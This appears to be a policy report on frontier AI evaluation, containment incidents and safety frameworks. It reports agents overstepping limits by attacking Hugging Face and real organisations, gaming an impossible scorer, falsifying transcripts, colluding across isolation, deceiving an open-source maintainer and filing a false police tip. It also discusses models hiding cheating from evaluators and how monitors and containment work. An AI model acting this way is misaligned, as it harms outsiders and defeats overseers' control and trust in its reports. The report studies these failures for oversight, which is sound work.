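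How much this helps depends on whether defenders can fix flaws before attackers catch up. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic says that most of the reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches. But it also says that some maintainers had asked it to slow down, and it had another 827 confirmed flaws still to report. Users then have to install each fix, which attackers can study to find the flaw. Google reported a fully automated attack in November involving software whose makers had just released security fixes.

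The head start was also shorter than it first looked. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported in May that GPT-5.5 seemed nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software flaws. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with safeguards, so attackers did not gain everything the partners had, but from then on the defenders' advantage depended largely on those safeguards holding.

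Restricting access also gives assessors time to test again. This mattered for Mythos Preview, because the first version failed to complete AISI's industrial range and a newer version completed it about a month later.

Developers disagree about how many defenders should get access. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026) quotes OpenAI rejecting the idea of limiting advanced cyber abilities to a very small group of partners. The company later let security vendors build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). When the US government asked it to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first, OpenAI complied but said this should not become the long-term default. Anthropic began with far fewer organisations, but it too thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations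 and individuals will eventually need such tools.

A wider programme fixes more software but is harder to keep secure. If each approved organisation had a 0.1% chance per month of letting an outsider in, the monthly chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and 99% with 5,000. Even a small programme may leak. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor. OpenAI has since required individual users of its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant logins, which makes stolen accounts less likely but doesn't protect against untrustworthy approved users.

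## Risks that arise before public release

A developer's own staff are usually the first to use a new model. They may work with it for months before the public can, and they often let it read company code, run experiments and change internal systems. A safety test just before release can therefore come long after first use.

Internal use of agents is growing fast. Hobbhahn's *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) cites an Anthropic estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. An agent in that role can do harm even if no outside user has access to it, for example by damaging research data or weakening a tool that monitors other agents. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as now emerging earlier, during development.

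Tests before internal use can be very short. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it let staff use Claude Mythos Preview more widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behavior appeared only after that review, during monitored use by staff. Anthropic was worried about long runs on networked systems, but a 24-hour review can't cover a run that takes three days. The institute wants developers to rely less on testing beforehand and more on live monitoring, repeated authorization and staged deployment. These measures would have to begin inside the company.

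### The attack on Hugging Face

Some models never reach a release decision. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the July attack on Hugging Face mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A policy that requires safety tests only before release would not have covered the prototype.

The attack grew out of a test in which OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a software exploitation benchmark, using several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

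Many of the agents had a task that was accidentally impossible. They looked for a way to pass anyway, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. They spent much of their effort trying to satisfy a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built. A broken task usually only lowers a score, but here it gave hundreds of persistent agents a reason to look outside the test.

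The public heard about the breach from its victim, Hugging Face, which announced it on 16 July. KQED reports that OpenAI said only days later that its models were responsible. Some people inside OpenAI seem to have known earlier that something was wrong. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley called it "reckless" not to take more drastic action once researchers knew what the agents were doing. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes an OpenAI employee who told *TIME* that related incidents had been happening internally for a while.

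The agents in this incident shared what they learned and reached milestones that, according to METR, they could not have reached on their own. Evaluators usually treat agents' attempts as independent, but tests of agents working separately may understate what a large group can do. Agents also falsified some entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale, which undermines evaluators' assumption that transcripts are accurate.

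### A government test on the open internet

In AISI's incident later that month, agents acted outside their task without escaping from the test environment. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do at their best. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the task that were aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

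Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would do the same again, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity, and some later agents used material that an earlier agent had left online.

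The activity began on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation itself, so the activity went undetected for about three days. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

AISI gives several reasons for what happened. The task was hard and the agent was persistent. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task's scope, although in others it misbehaved even though it had all the instructions it needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that had not seemed necessary with earlier models. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk for those models and was too slow to reconsider. AISI still can't say for certain when the agent understood that its targets were real.

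### Anthropic's tests and internal use

Claude had also reached real systems in four cyber tests that the same outside partner had built for Anthropic. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Claude may have believed that its targets were imaginary, so its behavior is weak evidence of what it would do knowingly. But the incidents show that evaluators can be wrong about whether a test is cut off from real systems.

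Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases. An automated scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

More cases came to light in October, when Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took two months to detect and report this, a delay that the police called unacceptable. The company described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all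 its internal evaluations.

Haiku 4.5 is a small model that had been public since 2025, so extra precautions for the most capable unreleased models would not have applied to it.

### Realism against containment

One remedy is to seal every test off from the internet. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that cybersecurity companies have done this with dangerous software for a generation, but that some now think certain AI models need controlled internet access. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, argues that evaluators can measure a model's capabilities only by getting as close as possible to the real threat. Lahav has an interest in the debate, since misconfigurations at Irregular gave models internet access during some evaluations. Still, an agent may well score lower without internet access.

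An isolated agent can still work out where it is. In April, AISI ran an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent inferred who one of its human operators was and identified the institute by name, which gave it good reason to suspect a test.

People outside the test never agreed to take part, and every run on the open internet puts them at some risk. If 1% of runs led to an action against an outsider, a series of 122 runs would have a 71% chance of including at least one such action. Rare behavior is the hardest to measure safely. By the 3/n rule, evaluators need 3,000 clean runs to show that fewer than one run in 1,000 goes wrong. If the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, there is a 95% chance that at least one of those 3,000 runs will go wrong.

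Monitoring reduces this risk but may not be enough. OpenAI plans to alert its safety teams to concerning behavior within 30 minutes, which is much faster than three days but still gives an agent time to act. A monitor that blocks actions immediately would be better. Suppose agents acted against outsiders in 8% of runs, as in AISI's test, and a monitor fully contained 95% of those runs. Over 122 independent runs, the chance that at least one harmful run was not fully contained would be about 39%. With a monitor that contained 99%, it would be about 10%.

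Evaluators therefore also have to limit what an agent can reach:

| Connection | Effect on the measurement | Risk to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| None | May understate ability, and the agent may recognize a test | Low, if the isolation works |
| Simulated internet | Closer to real use, but the agent may notice the imitation | Low, if the isolation works |
| Approved websites only | Leaves out some of an attacker's options | Mostly limited to those sites and their users |
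| Open internet | Closest to an attacker's conditions | Highest |

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and worked with the NCSC on three changes. It tightened its controls on internet access, so staff must now justify access instead of granting it by default. It introduced monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions while a test is running. It also now designs evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and has committed to more checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. AISI had resumed most of its evaluation work by 1 October, though it describes these changes as only a first phase.

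Evaluators can check that tasks are solvable without the loss of realism that limiting internet access probably causes. A solvable task gives a more accurate score and gives the agent less reason to misbehave. Clear instructions may also help with little effort, as an explicit ban on internet use did in AISI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra.

A developer that stops testing but keeps training will know less about its newest models, so it makes sense to pause both. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

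The incidents may also give developers more control over outside tests. After AISI told OpenAI about them, OpenAI said it would review how it handles evaluators' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review is a reasonable precaution, but it could let a company decide how realistic the tests of its own models are.

### Evaluators inside the developer

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Assessors also need to know why an agent looked for a way around its limits, which they may not learn from testing the finished model.

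Suppose evaluators catch early versions of a model cheating on 30% of tasks and the final version on 1%. As METR warned after testing GPT-5.6 Sol, such a drop could mean that the model has learned to avoid detection. An evaluator who can run earlier versions and see what the training rewarded can find out when the rate fell and what had changed. That might not show whether the model cheats less or hides it better, but it would be far better evidence than the final score alone.

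Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access because of evaluation awareness. It wants them to have "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, and to assess training runs. It has also called embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer, necessary for meaningful external testing.

In October 2024, AISI proposed testing models when they surpass the previous state of the art during training, and again after major changes such as new tools. Apollo Research adds a case for having outside specialists do some of this work. It accepts that developers will always know far more about their own training runs than outsiders, but argues that spotting a model that schemes against its developers takes different skills from building one, and that an outside group can use those skills at several companies. The Frontier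 Model Forum, an industry body, likewise sees outside assessment as a complement to internal work.

The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log agent misbehavior systematically and to have the most serious cases investigated in depth, including what "motives" drove the agent. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Much of the information about what people have observed from AI systems is inside the companies, and Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, told a subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers need reliable, factual information of this kind.

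The Hugging Face investigation is a small example of how working on site can help. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, but it invited them back after they raised questions about how it had assembled the data, and again after they reported that the data was incomplete. Until the third visit, the researchers also thought that a term used throughout the agents' messages meant a phase of a project, when it was actually an agent's name. A team that received one batch of files by email might never have discovered that mistake.

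### Access on the developer's terms

Evaluators who work inside a company may become less independent of it. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used free computing credits it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. METR's work excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and OpenAI's planned fixes. METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

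METR's researchers knew that a harsh report on OpenAI might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and METR says this concern affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions and says OpenAI removed nothing important to them beyond what the report notes. Readers can probably trust the facts, but the wording may be gentler because of this concern.

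Confidentiality makes the findings harder to check. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, with some others paraphrased. Apollo says an outside group can address this by examining sensitive material and publishing only its conclusion. This protects the developer's secrets but requires everyone else to trust the evaluator.

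Evaluators also need to keep some test questions private, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Position*. If an evaluator runs those questions on a developer's computers, the developer may be able to see them and could train a later model on them. Bucknall and colleagues therefore argue that outside evaluation has to protect the privacy of both the developer and the evaluator.

Key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). But evaluators also need enough time and complete records. METR's team had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. If all three researchers were on site for all six days, each would have had to read about 72 a day. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents instead, which METR describes as often unreliable. The data was also missing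 a small part of the agents' communication, and METR did not try to confirm the claims in OpenAI's own report.

Members of Congress have pressed OpenAI to disclose more information. Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report, and Rep. Casar's office objected in a letter that the company had not released the relevant logs. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about restrictions on the independent investigators, according to TechSpot. But Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish as much as it did.

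AISI also depends on developers' cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. A developer that expects an embarrassing result can refuse access, so the companies that grant access may be the ones with the least to hide. Apollo says its plan to pool expertise across companies works only if outside assessment of training runs becomes the norm, rather than a one-off arrangement with a single developer.

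## How safety frameworks allow for measurement error

Even when outsiders help with testing, the developer usually decides what the results mean for a release. The largest AI companies make these decisions under safety frameworks, which are published policies that define dangerous levels of ability, or thresholds, and describe what the company will do when a model reaches one. Because a test score can be several times too low, a company that only compared scores with a threshold would let some dangerous models through. To allow for this error, it can set a warning level below the threshold, assume that a model has crossed the threshold unless tests rule it out, retest on a schedule, or rely on safeguards rather than on the model's inability to do harm.

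### Three frameworks compared

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its test reports. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists to develop a new type of such weapon. Two further thresholds cover AI systems in positions where they could commit serious sabotage and systems that could automate or dramatically speed up research.

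Crossing a threshold used to have stricter consequences. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It says it can't commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead and a model that can automate AI research.

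OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document showing how its practices fit Californian and European rules, but said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

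Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version came out in September 2025, uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to reduce that risk. Its distinctive feature is the alert threshold, a formal warning level set so that a model should reach it before the critical level.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
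|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Automated tests, uplift trials, expert red teams, outside assessments | Automated tests with preset indicators, then closer study by experts | Early warning tests, then closer analysis of any model that reaches an alert threshold |
| Elicitation | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk | Approximate what a likely attacker could get, with refusals removed and the best available scaffold | Give the model the scaffolds and other aids that users will probably have |
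| Margin | No fixed buffer since 2024 | No fixed buffer | Alert threshold below the critical level |
| Retesting | With new releases, plus a risk report every three to six months | Before major releases and after major changes | Regularly, so that a warning comes before the critical level |

OpenAI has the clearest position on elicitation. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. But it doesn't say how far above that bound the model's true ability might be, which a decision-maker needs to know when a score falls just short of a threshold. Anthropic's wording has become looser since the 2024 version of its framework, which required testers to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries.

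Anthropic and OpenAI both measure some biological uplift against a fixed baseline, which keeps small increases from adding up unnoticed. Anthropic gives the example of comparing a weapons team that uses its model with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI compares novices who use its model with people who have only the tools of 2021.

### How large a margin would have to be

Suppose a company wants to add safeguards before any model reaches a time horizon of 8 hours on cyber tasks. AISI estimated the horizon of recent frontier models at about 2 hours with a small token budget and about 14 hours with a large one. The first estimate is well under the company's limit and the second is far over it. A company that tests only with the small budget would have to assume that the true horizon is about seven times the measured one.

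The margin also has to cover progress before the next test. If testing understates the horizon by a factor of E, successive models double the horizon every D months, and the company tests every T months, then

margin = E × 2^(T/D).

With E = 7, D = 4.7 and T = 6, the margin is about 17. The company would have to act on any model that scored above 28 minutes.

| Token budget in the test | Months until the next test | Margin | Score at which the company must act |
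|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 7 | 1 hour 9 minutes |
| Small | 3 | 11 | 44 minutes |
| Small | 6 | 17 | 28 minutes |
| Large | 6 | 2.4 | 3 hours 18 minutes |

Testing with the large budget reduces the margin far more than testing twice as often. It also avoids the mistaken restrictions that a crude margin would cause. If a model scores one hour with the small budget and only two hours with the large one, a company using a margin of 17 would restrict it, even though its horizon is well below the limit after allowing for six months of progress.

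The margin of 17 may be too small. AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with the large budget, and at that pace the margin would be about 29. The margin could also be too large, because the 14-hour estimate is uncertain and the growth factor is an allowance for later models that nobody has tested yet. A company that tests every new model before anyone uses it needs only the factor of seven for a release decision, with some allowance for better scaffolds and cheaper tokens after release.

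### Buffers and retesting in practice

The tests in Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Ability doesn't grow in proportion to compute, so someone had to predict how test scores would change as models grew.

Anthropic found that it couldn't make that prediction with confidence, and it dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. Anthropic's (2026) page on the policy's history also lists shortfalls from the first year. Tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic considered the risk of serious underelicitation low, but those tests had largely failed to establish the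 buffer.

Google DeepMind's alert threshold sits below the critical level, so it doesn't require such a precise forecast. In 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. It thought a later version might reach the critical level within months, and sped up its work on safeguards. The warning is useful only if it comes early enough. An alert threshold set at half the critical level would give 4.7 months' notice if ability doubled every 4.7 months, but no notice if weak elicitation meant the tests had measured only half of the model's ability.

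Retesting less often is sometimes better. Anthropic at first required tests every three months, and found that this pushed teams to run tests frequently instead of improving them. In 2024 it switched to testing after every six months of improvements made after training, or every fourfold increase in effective compute, whichever came first. Under the formula, testing every three months with E = 7 needs a margin of about 11. Testing every six months needs a smaller margin only if the extra time lets evaluators reduce E below about 4.5.

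Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report can describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, so the analysis could be seven months old by the time the next one appears. At AISI's lower rate of progress, the cyber horizon would have grown 2.8-fold in that time. Anthropic partly makes up for this by publishing a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

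### Assuming that a model has crossed the threshold

A company doesn't need a precise score if it treats doubt as a reason for safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people make biological weapons, so it released the model under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards (*System card*, 2025). It has since "conservatively" treated several stronger models as having reached CB-1. Similarly, OpenAI said in August that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

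This rule corrects for underelicitation, because a low score no longer counts as proof that a model lacks a capability. But it is easiest to follow when the company already has the safeguards and can afford them. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out that the model had, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage, rather than assuming that the model had crossed the threshold. The company had promised such reports for all models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so the doubt led to extra work without changing the conclusion.

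Under the July version of the policy, the threshold is crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably caused the pace of AI progress to double. For the second condition, only an increase in the overall pace counts. If progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI, and AI kept it at the usual rate, the model would not cross the threshold, even though AI had doubled the pace. Anthropic reasons that progress in such a case might well continue steadily rather than accelerate.

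In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 has not crossed this threshold. He cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. This estimate doesn't settle whether the threshold has been crossed, because speeding up research is different from doubling the overall pace of progress. But it is close enough to 2 that a company applying the CB-1 rule would have reason to assume the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic instead looks for positive evidence of a sustained doubling, so the burden of proof depends on which danger the company is assessing.

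### Biology verdicts from June to November

Anthropic's decisions on the CB-2 threshold required considerable judgment even after extensive testing. In June, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 was below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

For the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saved experts time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. With so few raters, one person's experience can change the overall result, and the low score might reflect how that chemist used the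 model. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

Another exercise came closer to testing the threshold's criterion, whether a model can replace scarce expertise. Five teams, each pairing biologists with people skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

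That result could support a much more worrying conclusion than Anthropic's. However, all five teams used the model, so the exercise can't show how large the gap between generalists and specialists would have been without it. The specialists also noticed a technical problem that the model had missed. And the teams only wrote plans, while CB-2 covers everything up to a working weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell below the threshold because of its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. The company still applied the expanded biology safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5, so the release did not depend entirely on that conclusion being right.

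Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reached the same conclusion, that the model met CB-1 but not CB-2. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. Anthropic again used the expanded safeguards.

Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for general use. Anthropic again judged that the model had not reached CB-2. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the system card, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

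Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but wants the company to say what result would have changed it. The estimated time saved rose by almost 80% in seven weeks. Without a threshold set in advance, nobody outside the company can tell whether that increase used up a tenth of the remaining margin or half of it.

Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance, because someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back. For example, if a second AI system could catch Mythos 5.2's errors of judgment, better elicitation alone might remove a weakness that Anthropic counts as disqualifying. Testing each release against its predecessor works well for gradual improvement, but it can't rule out such a jump after release.

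### Relying on safeguards

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) predicted that safety would increasingly depend on having the right safeguards in place. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary protections already exist. That is sensible when a capability test can no longer give a clear answer, but the company then has to measure the safeguards instead, and those measurements can also be wrong.

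Attack tests on safeguards may overlook people whom the safeguards don't cover. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic discovered that its bioweapon classifiers, which block dangerous requests, had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The discovery led the company to downgrade a verdict it had reached in February. Contractors may be much less likely than anonymous users to want a weapon, so the harm could be small. But no attack test on the classifiers would have revealed that they were off for these exchanges.

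A company can also leave a margin in its safeguards. For Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against attempts to get around them, which meant blocking more harmless requests. Few frameworks specify how strong safeguards must be. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that OpenAI's sections on safeguards are a weak commitment because they generally don't state any level of assurance. A margin in the capability test does little good if the company then accepts safeguards that stop only casual misuse.

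On the risk that a model acts against its developer, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that they are unlikely to be severely misaligned, and that monitoring would probably prevent most of the resulting harm. Because the case combines several arguments, an error in one need not ruin it. But Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. If a model recognized tests and behaved differently in them, both its abilities and its intentions could look safer than they are, so the first two arguments could fail together.

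### Do the reports justify the verdicts?

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman mainly complains that companies don't explain how their test results lead to their conclusions. In 2025, OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It reported four biology tests for its model o3, which did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these results put the model just below the threshold rather than above it, or what score would have changed its conclusion.

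The other companies had similar gaps. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests on weapons knowledge without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold and pointed out that Opus 4 was more capable, but a less capable model can still be dangerous. Google DeepMind's score on one test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Readers who saw only the first figure could not have known how much the score depended on the number of attempts allowed.

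The Mythos 5.1 system card improves on some of this by giving the rating scales, the scores that Anthropic considers notable, and the threshold each test bears on. On a test of virology questions with images, for example, human experts averaged 0.22 and the model scored 0.58. Readers can follow the reasoning for CB-1, where Anthropic already assumes the model has crossed the threshold, but for CB-2 the card lists the model's weaknesses without giving a level of performance that would count as crossing it.

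*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted every best practice in the group would have scored 54%.

One criterion in the risk treatment section was whether a company justified that its elicitation matched what likely attackers would do. The median score for that section was 21%. The median was 17% for risk analysis, which covers thresholds and how much risk a company will accept. Every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. No one can check whether a margin is large enough when the company hasn't said what probability of harm it should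 achieve.

Low scores don't necessarily mean poor testing, because Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. But a regulator or customer who has only the framework can't rely on practices that a company is free to drop. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which removed some commitments and added the risk reports.

### When caution costs too much

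The opposite complaint is that tests exaggerate what models can do, so a cautious company will restrict useful systems needlessly. One reader who replied to Stein-Perlman in 2025 argued that very high thresholds were justified because the tests didn't require long-term memory or learning on the job. On this view, those missing skills explain much of the gap between benchmarks and real usefulness, and underelicitation matters less than Stein-Perlman thinks.

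There is some evidence that benchmarks can overstate real-world capability. Models were already doing well on virology questions when a 2025 laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices, though the trial was too small to rule one out. Anthropic plans to retire an automated test of DNA design because its scorer may pass designs that would not work biologically. The scorer may also reject some valid approaches, so correcting it could raise or lower the score.

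The clearest evidence of excessive caution concerns safeguards rather than scores. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. At 5%, a million sessions would include 50,000 interventions. If each session had a different user and 100 of those users were seeking to cause serious harm, at least 99.8% of the interventions would affect someone else. Users whose harmless requests were caught still got an answer, but from a weaker model.

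Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. For about two months, biologists had faced many blocks that the company later decided were unnecessary. This was a real drawback, but the wide safety margin had allowed Anthropic to release the model in June instead of waiting for more precise safeguards. The company could also undo the excess blocking, unlike a mistaken release of dangerous weights.

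### What state law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal use. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers.

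New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

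None of these requirements sets a minimum token budget, a standard of elicitation or the size of a margin. A developer could publish its framework on time, follow it exactly and still test its models badly. Fining companies for breaking their own promises may also discourage them from making precise ones. It would be much easier to show that a company had used a fivefold margin after promising a sevenfold one than to show that its testing was not "appropriate".

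Illinois's audits could help if the auditors examine how the developer tested its models. Comparing the company's conduct with its framework can confirm that a test took place, but reading the transcripts and rerunning part of the test with a larger budget might also show that the score was too low. The European Union's code of practice already sets requirements for elicitation that auditors can measure against.
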